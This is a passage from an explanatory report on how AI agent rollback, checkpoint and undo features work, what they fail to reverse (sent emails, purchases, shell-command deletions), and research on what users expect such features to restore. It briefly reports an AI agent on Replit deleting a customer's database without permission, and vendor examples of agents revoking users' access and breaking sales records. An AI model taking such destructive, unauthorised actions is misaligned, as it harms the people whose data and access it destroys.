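Replit goes further than the others because its rollback can include a database. An app on Replit has a development database for building and testing, and a production database for the live data that customers create and use. According to Replit's page on restoring databases, a checkpoint rollback returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to their earlier state, but does not change the production database.

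Two Replit pages differ on whether a rollback restores the development database by default. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says the database is restored only if users select it under additional options, but the confirmation dialog shown on the page about restoring databases lists it among the things that will be restored. The pages may describe different versions of the product. Users should read the dialog before confirming, especially if they have entered test data they want to keep.

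Replit offers point-in-time restore for production databases. It keeps a continuous history, for seven days by default, and the owner can restore the database to any second in that period. The owner can also shorten the period to as little as six hours, extend it to 28 days on some plans, or turn the feature off.

Imagine that the shop runs on Replit. At 14:05 the agent changes the trade discount in the production database for every client. The owner notices at 16:00, after 12 new orders have come in. She has several ways to respond:

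| Response | Discounts | The 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Still wrong | Still there |
| Point-in-time restore to just before 14:05 | Correct | Gone from the database |
| Restore last night's backup | Correct | Gone, along with everything else since the backup |
| Write the old discounts back | Correct, if she has the old values | Still there |

The orders that disappear from the database still stand for the clients who placed them, some of whom may already have paid. The owner could enter the 12 orders again afterwards, but she should copy them elsewhere before she restores the database, because Replit then lets users restore to a still earlier moment but not forward again. With checkpoints, a user who has rolled back too far can roll forward. If she makes new changes first, the later checkpoints become a separate branch of the history.

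The backup in the table comes from an optional daily schedule. Replit keeps each backup for 7 to 28 days, depending on the plan and the user's choice. It makes no backups while the database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access. Restoring a backup does not delete the data it replaces, but the user needs Replit support to recover that data.

Restoring the production database leaves the app's code unchanged. If the agent altered both, the owner must restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Otherwise, new code can end up running on old data even when both undo features work as documented. This matters in practice because Replit's agent deleted a customer's database without permission in July 2025.

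### Rollback products for companies

Larger companies can buy recovery software that covers more systems. Rubrik, a data security company, released Agent Rewind in August 2025. According to Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025), the software traces each change back to the agent's prompt and plan, and can reverse changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Rubrik's examples of agent mistakes include a sales agent that cut the link between a deal and a customer's account, and an onboarding system that revoked access for hundreds of active users.

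Rubrik Agent Rewind works from snapshots of systems that Rubrik's Agent Cloud software already monitors, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* explains, so what it can recover depends on what the customer has connected beforehand. In a sales document, Rubrik claims that customers can reverse exactly what the agent did, without downtime or affecting unrelated systems. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind*, an analyst's account, reports that Rubrik claims minimal downtime rather than none. It also describes safeguards to stop an agent from making the same changes again during recovery.

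These are the seller's claims or summaries of them. The promise to reverse only the agent's changes is also hard to keep in some cases. As in Waghmare and Sufi's merge tests, software cannot always separate an agent's edit from a later one, such as an employee's correction to the same sales record. Restoring access for hundreds of users also can't undo the hours they spent locked out.

Rubrik has acknowledged a wider limit. Devvret Rishi, its general manager of AI, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, as are actions "outside of your four walls of control". His warning is more informative than the sales document because customers can use it to decide where to keep a person in charge of approvals. His wording allows for cases where a bank or supplier agrees to help reverse such actions.

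Cohesity (2026), a data protection vendor, announced a strategy called Enterprise AI Resilience. The company claims to keep snapshots that nobody can alter and to restore agents and their data to the same point in time. The protected material includes the agents' memory, the policies that govern them, their training data and the searchable stores they retrieve information from.

Cohesity has also partnered with ServiceNow, which makes software for building and managing agents. MSP Channel's *Cohesity and ServiceNow* says the partnership aims to return both the agent and the affected systems to a trusted state, because disabling an agent does not repair the data it has corrupted. BriefGlance's *Cohesity and ServiceNow Partner to Fortify AI Agent Resilience* reports that the companies expected the combined product later in 2026.

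Restoring an agent's memory along with its data prevents the memory from including work that the restored data no longer contains. However, it can still leave the agent with no record of payments it has already made.

### One rewind after five effects

Now suppose that the shop owner uses Claude Code and gives it one prompt: "Set up a site for trade customers and tell the Harbour Hotel about its new discount." The agent takes five actions:

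1. It edits the website's configuration file with an editing tool.
2. It deletes a folder of product photos with a shell command.
3. It changes the hotel's discount in the production database from 10% to 15%.
4. It emails the hotel about the discount.
5. It buys a domain name for the new site.

The owner didn't want any of this to happen yet, so she opens the rewind menu, picks her prompt and chooses to restore both code and conversation.

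| Effect | After the rewind | Other recovery route | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file edited | Old contents return | Version control, if she had saved a version | Effects of the new settings while they were live |
| Photo folder deleted | Still missing | A backup, or version control if it held the photos | Loss of photos added since the last copy |
| Discount changed | Still 15% | Write back 10%, or restore the database | Orders placed at 15%; a full restore also erases later records |
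| Hotel emailed | Message still delivered | No recall; she can send a correction | The hotel knows about the offer |
| Domain bought | Still registered and paid for | Cancellation, if the registrar allows it | A fee, or the full price |

The rewind restores one of the five. The conversation also goes back, so the screen shows the project as it was before she sent the prompt, with the prompt back in the input box.

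Another product might recover more of the files. Cline saves a copy after every action, so its snapshots should recover the photos if the folder was part of the project. Gemini CLI's `/restore` should also recover them if the owner had enabled it, because the agent edited the configuration file before it deleted the folder. IBM Bob would not recover the photos, because its snapshots exclude images, and it would not restore the configuration file if that was a `.env` file. Claude Code's exception for files that an editing tool had already changed is unlikely to help with photos, which agents rarely edit as text.

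A general restore would be excessive for the discount. The owner knows the old value and can quickly write it back, provided she has access to the database and no hotel order has gone through at 15%. If one has, she must decide whether to honour the price.

The domain purchase is the hardest to classify in advance as reversible or not, because that depends on the registrar's refund terms. If the registrar gives no refunds, cancelling may remove the registration without returning the money. Microsoft's general advice to use the external service's recovery controls is sound, but it helps only if the service has them.

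Because she chose to restore the conversation as well as the code in the rewind menu, the agent may repeat the email and the purchase if she resends the prompt. If she had restored only the code, the agent would still have had a record of both, but its information about the files would have been outdated. Google warns Gemini CLI users that they may need to tell the model when they have reverted only the code. When an agent's actions have had external effects, restoring only the code therefore looks safer, as long as the user tells the agent what has changed.

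*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that lets an agent keep some information when it rewinds. The agent decides when it is stuck, picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of the failed attempt. The system then restores the agent's context and workspace files to that checkpoint and adds the summary to the context. In tests on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, it completed more tasks than three alternatives, including continuing from the current state and starting again with notes from earlier attempts.

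These results concern whether agents finish their work. Zhuang and colleagues state that the system cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. When it restores a checkpoint, it does not repeat the calls made before that point, because it restores their results from a log, but nothing similar prevents it from repeating later calls. The agent's summary could mention that it has already emailed the hotel, but the summary's stated purpose is to record failed ideas and strategies to try next.

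## What users expect an undo feature to cover

When the shop owner rewound her prompt, Claude Code reversed one of the agent's five effects. It is unclear whether she would have predicted that. Searches of research preprints found no study of what people think an agent's rewind or checkpoint would restore, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The available evidence is indirect and comes from research on how well people follow an agent's work, how they react when it sends an email, and how they decide what to permit.

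### Knowing what the agent has done

Users need to know what an agent changed to predict what an undo feature will restore. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37 participants, few of whom had much experience with agents that operate a computer's screen. Each participant supervised an agent working across several applications, once through a chat window and once through TaskVM, the researchers' own interface, which shows the applications' current state beside the values the user wants. The agent's own steps were the same in both conditions because the researchers replayed recorded runs.

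In some tasks, participants rated their confidence and then answered three questions about the agent's changes, its current goals and the rules governing the task. With the chat window, their confidence averaged 70.8%, but they answered all three questions correctly in only 9 of 20 cases (45%). Yang and colleagues treat the difference as overconfidence, but participants may have taken the rating to mean the share of answers they expected to get right. They got 73.3% of the individual questions right, so on that reading their confidence was about accurate.

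Participants using TaskVM answered everything correctly in 12 of 21 cases, with almost the same confidence as when using the other interface. Only eight participants answered questions in both conditions, so the comparison between interfaces is weak. The scores also combine several topics, so it's impossible to tell from them what anyone believed about rollback.

Eleven of the 37 participants used rollback at least once with TaskVM, compared with two in the chat condition, and most of these uses came outside the two tasks that scripted an undo request. Participants also rated their control over recovery higher with TaskVM, at 5.56 out of 7 compared with 4.63. The rollback dialog marks effects that TaskVM can't automatically compensate for, so the higher ratings aren't evidence that participants overestimated their control. Rollback alone may not explain the difference in ratings, because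 the two interfaces differed in many other ways.

Public complaints show that some users discover the limits of a recovery feature only when they run into them. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected reports of recovery features in real use across 38 coding agents and other agent systems. Of the 15 reports about rollback, only one describes a full recovery. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that its revert command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

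These figures are not a failure rate, because people tend to report problems and say nothing when undo works. Across all the recovery features in the study, 98 of 128 reports rest only on GitHub issues, the public pages where users report faults. AI agents also did the initial labeling, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Above all, a complaint doesn't show what the user believed beforehand. The Aider user may have expected undo to spare their own work, or may not have thought about it at all.

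### Students whose agent sent an email

Beliefs about sent messages are a good test of the overestimate, because no checkpoint described so far covers a delivered email. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. They selected the students from 64 who had answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

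Each session lasted about 45 minutes. The students did the tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered seven questions, each rating a different aspect of the experience from 1 to 5, and described what had seemed most confusing or risky. The table gives the averages for three of the ratings, with the researchers' labels for the tasks.

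| Task | Stakes | Reversibility | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
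| Check an assignment before submission | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest in the email task, significantly lower than in every other task except schedule planning. The wish for approval was highest there, significantly higher than in all four other tasks. In their comments, all 20 students brought up that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation.

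The result counts against a general belief that sent messages can be recalled. If the students had thought they could read the email after it was sent and recall it if necessary, they would have had less reason to insist on seeing it first.

People may want to approve an action even if they believe it can be undone. Someone who thinks she can recall an email may still not want her professor to read it in the meantime, or may want to see anything that goes out in her name. The researchers did not ask the students whether the email could be recalled, and they offered no undo feature. The study therefore doesn't test the overestimate hypothesis, which concerns people who have such a feature.

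The researchers' explanation that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders reduced trust also has a problem. They labelled the submission check irreversible too, yet it produced the lowest wish for approval of any task. The label fits that task poorly, because the agent only identified the right file and checked for missing material, and nothing irreversible would happen until the student submitted the assignment. In the email task, by contrast, the agent took the final step itself, the message was addressed to another person, and no draft appeared beforehand. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate such factors.

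The study has other limitations. The email task always came second, right after a harmless file search, so surprise may have raised the ratings. The students also knew that the message was going to a test account. The researchers expect a real email to provoke a stronger reaction, which is plausible but untested. The 20 computer science students probably know more than most people about how email works, so their answers are weak evidence about the users most likely to be mistaken.

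In the schedule task, eight students were surprised to discover that OpenClaw had written a schedule file to their folder. This finding may matter more for file checkpoints, because a user who doesn't know that a file exists can't have an expectation about whether undo will remove it.

### What practitioners say about permissions and recovery

Professionals who use agents at work might be expected to know more. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries between June and August 2026. They then turned the recurring themes into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which excluded anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents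 may be overrepresented.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents claimed to understand fully how their agent behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Many based it on what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were unsure about the rest. One interviewee, P11, said that nobody can really perceive what subagents are doing or what instructions they are following. This matters for users of Claude Code because its rewind feature misses most subagent edits.

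Practitioners were much more comfortable with some permissions than others:

- 98.1% were more likely to grant an agent read-only access than other permissions.
- 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.
- 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it.

The reluctance about deletion resembles the students' reaction to the email. People who believed that rewind could restore any file would have less reason to treat deletion differently from reading. This is again only an inference, since a practitioner may refuse to allow deletion because restoring files is a nuisance or because the agent rarely needs to delete anything.

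Only P12 clearly described in the interviews how recoverability affects a decision. When an agent asks to delete a file, P12 asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the file personally. P12 also keeps backups and uses Git so that mistakes are recoverable. P12 doesn't rely on an agent's own undo feature, which is the opposite of what the overestimate hypothesis predicts.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that users consider whether an action can be undone, and they recommend that permission prompts show whether and how it can be rolled back. The recommendation is sensible, but most of their evidence on recoverability comes from one participant, P12, and they don't report testing whether anyone's beliefs about recovery were correct. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) found that reversibility was among the conditions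 for granting agents more autonomy. That finding doesn't show whether developers know which agent actions can already be reversed.

### Deleted data and two opposite errors

Research on online deletion has examined more directly what people think happens to their data. For *If I press delete, it's gone*, four Google researchers (Murillo, Kramm and colleagues, 2018) interviewed 22 people in Germany and asked them to draw what happens after they press "delete". They also held two focus groups with a total of seven experts, who discussed what ordinary users would benefit from knowing.

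Four of the 22 participants described deletion only in terms of the interface: buttons, checkboxes and a trash bin. The other 18 knew that something also happens behind the screen, though they often used "server" and "cloud" interchangeably. Sixteen recognised that deletion takes time. Beliefs about other people's copies depended on the service. Eleven participants said an email is stored with its recipient, while only three mentioned anything similar for social media.

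Users may wrongly believe that lost data can be recovered or that retained data is gone. The experts in Murillo and colleagues' study worried mainly about users who believe their data is gone when the provider or another user still has it, because this puts their privacy at risk. Experiments on message deletion and private browsing have largely addressed the same concern.

Users can overestimate an agent's undo feature in two ways, depending on what the agent did. If it deleted the shop's photos, the owner might think undo can restore them when they can't be recovered. If it emailed the Harbour Hotel, she might think undo has removed the message from the hotel's inbox when it is still there. A researcher who asks only about deleted files or only about sent messages would miss one of these mistakes.

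In Murillo and colleagues' interviews, half of the participants mentioned that an email's recipient holds a copy, which fits the students' reaction to OpenClaw. The other half may have known this too, because the study counted only what people mentioned.

The interview script included questions about whether participants could recover a deleted item and whether the provider could. The published tables don't report those answers separately, but they show why participants thought providers kept data. For email, eight participants mentioned law enforcement and only two mentioned backups for user recovery. For social media, the numbers were six and one. So people who believed that deleted data survived did not usually describe it as available to them.

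That is some evidence that people are not generally overconfident about recovery, but the setting was very different from using an agent. The participants were thinking about items they had deleted themselves, one at a time, in a familiar service. An agent may delete files its user never looked at, using methods the user wouldn't have chosen.

### Three sources of a wrong prediction

A user may wrongly predict what rewind will reverse for at least three reasons. She may not know one of the feature's limits, she may forget it while working, or she may remember it but not know which tool the agent used.

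Suppose the shop owner knows from Claude Code's documentation that rewind usually misses changes made by shell commands. She asks the agent to combine her website's delivery and returns pages, neither of which it has edited before. The agent copies the returns policy into the delivery page with an editing tool, then deletes the returns page with a shell command. In its summary, the agent writes, "I combined the two pages and removed the old one."

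She dislikes the result and decides to rewind the code. The summary doesn't mention a command, so she assumes the agent used only its editing tools and expects to get both pages back.

| Moment | Delivery page | Returns page |
|---|---|---|
| Before her prompt | Delivery policy | Returns policy |
| After the agent's work | Delivery and returns policies | Deleted |
| What she expects after the rewind | Delivery policy | Returns policy |
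| What the rewind produces | Delivery policy | Still deleted |

The rewind has made things worse, because the returns policy was still on the website inside the combined page and is now in neither file. If she restored only the code, the agent may still have the text in the conversation and be able to rebuild the page. Otherwise she needs a backup or an earlier version from Git.

She understood rewind correctly but made a mistaken assumption about what the agent had done. The same prediction could have come true in Cline, whose snapshots also cover changes made by commands.

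Each source of error would look different to a researcher, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Why she predicts wrongly | Her answer to "Does rewind restore a file deleted by a shell command?" | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the limit | Wrong | A plain statement of what rewind covers |
| She knows the limit but forgets it while working | Right | A reminder in the rewind menu |
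| She doesn't know that the agent used a command | Right | A list of the files that rewind will leave as they are |

A survey with only this question would therefore undercount the people at risk. It would score the owner who lost her returns policy as fully correct. Showing people the agent's summary and asking them to predict the result would reveal all three mistakes, but researchers would also need to ask about the rule and the tool to tell the mistakes apart.

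No one has measured how often agent users misjudge undo because they never knew its limits or because they forgot them. Not knowing seems likely, since there are many exceptions and they vary widely between products. Forgetting is plausible for people who work fast. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. But these answers are about attention to prompts, and nobody tested whether the respondents also forgot what undo could restore.

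Murillo and colleagues' counts are weak evidence of the same thing. Eleven participants named the recipient as a place where an email is stored, but only seven in the whole study mentioned that other people might still have a copy of something they had deleted. So at least four people said that recipients store emails but were not counted as applying this to deletion. Differences in how the researchers coded the answers could also explain this.

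There is better evidence that users often don't know which tool the agent used. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40.2% of respondents sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring, and only 25.2% reported focusing on the command or title when a permission request appeared. P17 found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. P12, the interviewee with the backups, had approved an action and then seen the agent do something different from what they expected. Better documentation would help such users only a little, because they would have to check the record of the agent's actions to find out which tool it used.

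Waghmare and Sufi argue that an agent should act alone only when someone has verified that the particular action can be reversed, and that having an undo command is not enough. Before the agent deletes the returns page, the shop owner would have to check whether rewind can restore it. She can do that only if the agent tells her how it intends to delete the page.

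## How labels such as rewind, restore and undo send shape expectations

If an agent doesn't explain how it will delete a page, the shop owner has little except the undo feature's name to judge what can be reversed. "Rewind" has no object, so she has to work out what will go back. If she assumes it means "everything the agent did", she expects more than Anthropic's documentation says it covers. "Restore code" specifies what will be restored, so she has less reason to expect it to affect an inbox.

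Companies also use the same word for different things. Rewind can restore files in Claude Code, for example, but doesn't change them in Kiro. The table compares the literal meaning of five labels with what the features do. LangGraph, which appears in the table, is a library for building agents out of separate steps.

| Label | Taken literally | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind (Claude Code) | Everything goes back | Restores most files the agent changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both |
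| Restore Checkpoint (VS Code) | The situation at the checkpoint returns | Restores files the agent edited and removes later turns of the conversation |
| Time travel (LangGraph) | The user revisits or changes the past | Resumes from a saved state and runs the later steps again |
| Undo Send (Gmail) | A sent message comes back | Stops a message during a short delay before sending |
| Recall (Outlook) | A delivered message comes back | Takes a message back in some circumstances |

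### Undo Send and recall

Despite its name, Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying messages. When Google (2009) launched the feature, it explained that Gmail holds a message for five seconds and cannot pull back one that has already gone. If the user clicks "Undo" in time, Gmail doesn't send the message. Users can now choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*.

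Some descriptions of the feature follow the label more closely than the mechanism. Fortune (2015) told readers that they could retract an email after sending it. On Google's own blog, Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023) promoted the feature as a way to recall emails. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* also uses "recall" in its title, but warns that emails can't be recalled once the delay has passed. These writers may have used "recall" as shorthand, and their wording doesn't show how many users take the label literally.

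The distinction hardly matters to someone who spots a typo right after pressing Send, because the recipient never sees the message either way. It matters much more when an agent sends the email. If the shop owner's agent emails four customers at the start of a ten-minute task, even the longest delay will have run out well before she reads the agent's summary. If the agent sends the emails through another program, she may never see Gmail's button.

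A true recall acts on a message already in the recipient's mailbox, so whether it works depends on who controls that mailbox. When Undo Send launched, eWeek reported that Outlook's Recall and AOL's Unsend could take email back under specific circumstances. AOL's feature worked only on messages between AOL members. Someone who has seen a recall work with a colleague could easily expect it to work with the Harbour Hotel, whose mailbox is on another company's server.

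### Time travel that repeats the work

LangGraph's time travel has two forms, which LangChain, the company behind the library, calls replay and fork. A replay starts from a saved checkpoint. It reuses the results of the steps before that point and runs the later steps again, including any requests to outside services. Suppose the shop's agent runs on LangGraph and the owner replays its work from a checkpoint just before it sent the emails:

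| Step | First run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Find the affected customers | Agent searches the orders | Saved result |
| Write the email | Agent writes it | Saved result |
| Send the email | Four emails go out | Four more emails go out |

She could instead fork the run before the agent writes the email, correct the price in the saved state and continue. The customers would then receive a second email with the right price but would still have the first. A fork adds a new branch and leaves the original history intact. LangChain states explicitly that it does not roll anything back.

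The documentation for Weavescope, another agent library, includes a similar warning and suggests safeguards such as human review before the agent writes to an outside system. A programmer who reads either page should understand the risk. But the shop owner, using an app that somebody else built with the library, might see only a button marked "time travel".

Some databases also have a feature called time travel, which usually lets users read or restore data as it stood at an earlier moment, much like Replit's point-in-time restore. Someone who learned the term from databases would have no reason to expect time travel to send email.

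### What people expected "delete" to do

*User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, by Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues, reports an experiment on what people expect to happen when they delete a message. In February 2018, the researchers tested 125 visitors to a German university cafeteria, randomly assigning each person to WhatsApp, Skype or Facebook Messenger. Participants sent a message from a phone the researchers supplied, saw it arrive on a second phone and deleted it from the first. They said where they thought the deletion had taken effect before the researchers showed them the second phone again and asked whether the result matched their expectations.

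Skype and Messenger each had a single delete function. WhatsApp asked users to choose between "Delete for me" and "Delete for everyone".

| App | Effect of deleting | Expected the recipient's copy to go | Said the result matched |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WhatsApp | Depended on the choice; 36 of 39 chose "everyone" | 29 of 39 | 31 of 39 (80%) |
| Skype | Removed both copies | 12 of 41 | 20 of 41 (49%) |
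| Facebook Messenger | Removed only the sender's copy | 7 of 45 | 32 of 45 (71%) |

Schnitzler and colleagues treat the last column as the share of people who assessed the effect correctly. On that measure, the difference between WhatsApp and Skype was statistically significant, while Messenger did not differ significantly from either. But participants gave these answers after seeing the result, and the answers don't fit their earlier predictions very well. In the Skype group, only 12 people had expected the recipient's copy to disappear, yet 20 said afterwards that the result matched their expectations, so at least eight of them had not predicted it. Some mismatches had little to do with scope. For instance, five WhatsApp participants attributed theirs to the note the app leaves in place of a deleted message.

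Skype and Messenger used the same word for different functions. Skype removed both the sender's and the recipient's copies, while Messenger removed only the sender's. In both groups, most people did not expect the recipient's copy to be removed, so most of the Skype group underestimated the feature. Only seven people in the Messenger group overestimated it. Participants did not simply expect what they wanted, since 19 people in the Messenger group said they preferred a deletion to remove both copies.

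Explicit wording may explain WhatsApp's encouraging result, but the apps also differed in other ways. WhatsApp participants had just picked the outcome themselves, so most of them needed only to remember their choice and believe the app. Even then, at least seven people who had chosen "Delete for everyone" did not mark the message as gone from the recipient's phone. Familiarity may also explain the result, since 34 of 39 people in the WhatsApp group already used WhatsApp, while 12 of 41 in the Skype group used Skype and 21 of 45 in the Messenger group used Messenger. Schnitzler and colleagues leave open whether names such as "delete", "recall" and "unsend" produce different expectations.

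### "Autopilot" and "private"

Research on driver assistance comes closer to isolating the effect of a name. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Each driver answered questions about two of the five names, chosen at random. Interviewers gave the names without the car brands or any description, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from IIHS, a US road-safety institute. With "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise".

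The drivers had only the name and whatever they already associated with it. Tesla's Autopilot had been in the news, so some may have answered based on the car's reputation. The survey also measured what drivers considered safe, and they may behave differently on the road. Still, the survey is fairly good evidence that a name can change what people believe about a system's limits.

Private browsing resembles rewind more closely, because it too has a boundary that users can't see. It stops a browser from keeping a session's history and cookies on the user's computer, but does not hide the session from websites, employers or internet providers. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu, Gupta and colleagues asked 460 people to imagine a new browser with such a mode and predict what would happen in 20 situations.

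Nearly everyone understood some effects on the computer itself. For example, about 95% knew that the browser's history menu would not list the pages they had visited. They did much worse on effects beyond the computer. 56.3% thought that Google would not save their searches even while they were logged in to a Google account, and 37.0% thought that an employer could not track them on its network. If users misjudge rewind in the same way, they will correctly predict its effect on the price list but not on the hotel's inbox.

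Some participants reasoned from the name. One concluded that internet providers could not collect a user's browsing history because that would violate privacy. Wu and colleagues suspect that "private" suggests more than the mode provides, and such answers make this seem likely. But they introduced the feature to everyone as "private browsing mode", so they could not compare that name with a more modest one.

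### From a broad label to an overestimate

None of these studies asked about an AI agent. They can support an argument about agent labels only by analogy, and the argument has four premises:

1. A label such as "rewind" names a return to the past without saying what returns.
2. Users who lack better information predict the result from the label.
3. They read the label broadly, so they expect it to reverse effects outside the recovery boundary.
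4. They rely on that expectation before they discover that it is wrong.

The wording settles the first premise, at least for a bare button. The Autopilot survey is good evidence that people predict from labels. The premise that they read "rewind" broadly is doubtful. "Autopilot" and "private" led many people to expect too much, but most people who pressed "Delete" in Skype expected too little, possibly because "delete" applies to a single item in front of the user, while "private" describes a whole session. "Rewind" is more like "private" because it refers to a stretch of time. However, a label is unlikely to override what people already know about email, and the students who wanted to approve OpenClaw's message before it was sent may well have had that knowledge.

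A simple experiment could test this premise. Researchers would show people the same agent run and menu, call the feature "Rewind" for some and "Restore edited files" for others, and ask which effects it would reverse. They would have to collect predictions before revealing the result, because the Skype group's answers looked much better afterwards.

Research on private browsing gives little support to one objection to the last premise, which is that experienced users may learn the scope through use. Someone who rewinds every day will sooner or later find that a deleted folder hasn't come back. But participants who used private mode for more of their own browsing were less confident and did not score higher. Wu and colleagues suggest that these participants had run into events that challenged their assumptions. If so, they learned from experience to doubt the mode but did not learn its limits.

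One participant in that study had tested private mode herself. She searched in it while logged in to Google, and when the search didn't come up later as a suggestion, she concluded that Google hadn't saved it. Google had probably recorded it anyway. A correctly restored price list could mislead the shop owner in the same way.

A study of driving also found that experience did not fully correct first impressions. The AAA Foundation, a road-safety charity, briefly trained 90 drivers who had never used partial automation, then had them drive a car equipped with it. The training emphasised the system's limits for some drivers and its capabilities for others, according to a US Department of Transportation (2020) account of what appears to be the same study. Many of the differences in the drivers' understanding persisted after the drive, and some grew. The study covered only a single drive, so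 it doesn't rule out learning over months.

How much users learn probably depends on what they can see. A shop owner will notice missing product photos when she next opens her site, but she may never hear from a customer who saw a wrong price and bought a kettle elsewhere. So users will probably correct their beliefs about files faster than their beliefs about external effects.

### Wording that states the scope

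Interfaces can also specify what will be restored. Claude Code's menu lists code and conversation as separate options, and the program warns users how many linked files it skipped. This is clearer than "rewind" alone, but users still have to infer that restoring code won't retract an email already sent to a hotel.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose that designers describe undo by its consequences as well as by the command it reverses. They point out that reverting a local file does not withdraw a release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data someone has already copied. For the owner's rewind after five effects, a description of this kind might read:

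> Your configuration file will return to its earlier version. The photo folder will stay deleted. The Harbour Hotel will keep your email and its 15% discount. The domain will stay registered.

Shi and DiFranzo want designers to tell users when recovery is impossible and to put a stronger check before the action. That would help the owner more than an accurate rewind menu, because she opens the menu only after the email has gone. They base this proposal on an audit of 63 research papers and other public documents, of which only two clearly described recovery. They collected no data from users, so they can't show that such wording would change what anyone believes.

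Wu and colleagues tested how wording affects people's understanding of private browsing. They randomly gave each participant one of 13 explanations of the mode, 12 from real browsers and one that the researchers had made deliberately vague. People who read the vague text got an average of 10.4 out of 14 questions right. The current and previous versions of Chrome's desktop explanation, which both told readers who could still see their activity, raised the average to 11.1 and 11.3. None of the other ten made a statistically significant difference. The Chrome texts added only about one correct answer, even though the researchers had specifically asked participants to read the explanation.

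The effect on a single belief could be much larger. Firefox's desktop explanation stated that an employer could still know which pages the user visited, and 17.1% of its readers thought an employer couldn't. Its mobile explanation omitted this and advertised protection from tracking, and 45.7% of its readers thought an employer couldn't track them. The two texts differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that plainly stating a limit can correct beliefs about it.

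A true statement can also mislead people about something related. Among people who read in the Firefox desktop text that the browser would save their downloads, 77.1% wrongly expected it to also keep the file names in its downloads list, compared with 32.4% of those who read the vague text. A rewind menu with the text "files the agent edited will be restored" could similarly mislead the owner, who might well count a file that the agent deleted by command as one it had edited.

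Training had mixed results in a second driving study that IIHS describes. Researchers gave half of 80 volunteers a short orientation to the icons on a car's dashboard display, then showed all of the volunteers videos of the display. Many of the trained volunteers could recognise when lane centring was inactive, which most of the others could not, but the trained volunteers often couldn't explain why it was inactive. Most people in both groups misunderstood the display when the car ahead was too far away for the system to detect. This suggests that users who are told what a rewind icon or warning means may still not know why a file was left out, or when it will happen again.

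To describe consequences, the software must also be able to identify them. A program that copies files before editing them can easily list those files. The effects of a shell command are harder to list, because one line can delete a folder, change a database and send an email, and the program may not detect all three. If the menu lists only the effects the program detects, the owner may assume the list is complete. The menu would therefore also have to show her any commands whose effects the program could not identify.

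## Whether Git makes a coding agent's mistakes recoverable

Anthropic and Microsoft both point users to Git for changes their own checkpoints miss. Git can restore a recorded version of a file no matter which tool the agent used to change it.

In its strongest form, the belief behind this advice is that once work is committed to Git and a copy exists that the agent cannot alter, the user can restore it after almost any bad edit. This is correct. If the owner of the kettle shop commits her website on Monday and sends a copy to a server the agent can't reach, she can get Monday's files back on Friday even if the agent has overwritten every page. But four conditions have to hold:

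- She committed the work before the agent changed it.
- The commit contains the version she has in mind.
- At least one copy of the commit is out of the agent's reach.
- The damage is to files that Git was recording.

### Where Git keeps a file

A file can have several versions in Git at once, and only some of them are in the project's history. Perez De Rosso and Jackson (2013), in *What's Wrong with Git?*, distinguish four:

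- The working version is the ordinary file on disk. Together, these files make up the working tree.
- The staged version is a copy that the user has marked for the next commit with `git add`. Git keeps it in the staging area.
- The committed version is the one recorded in the latest commit on a branch, which is a named line of development.
- A stashed version is one that the user has set aside with `git stash`, which also returns the working file to its committed version.

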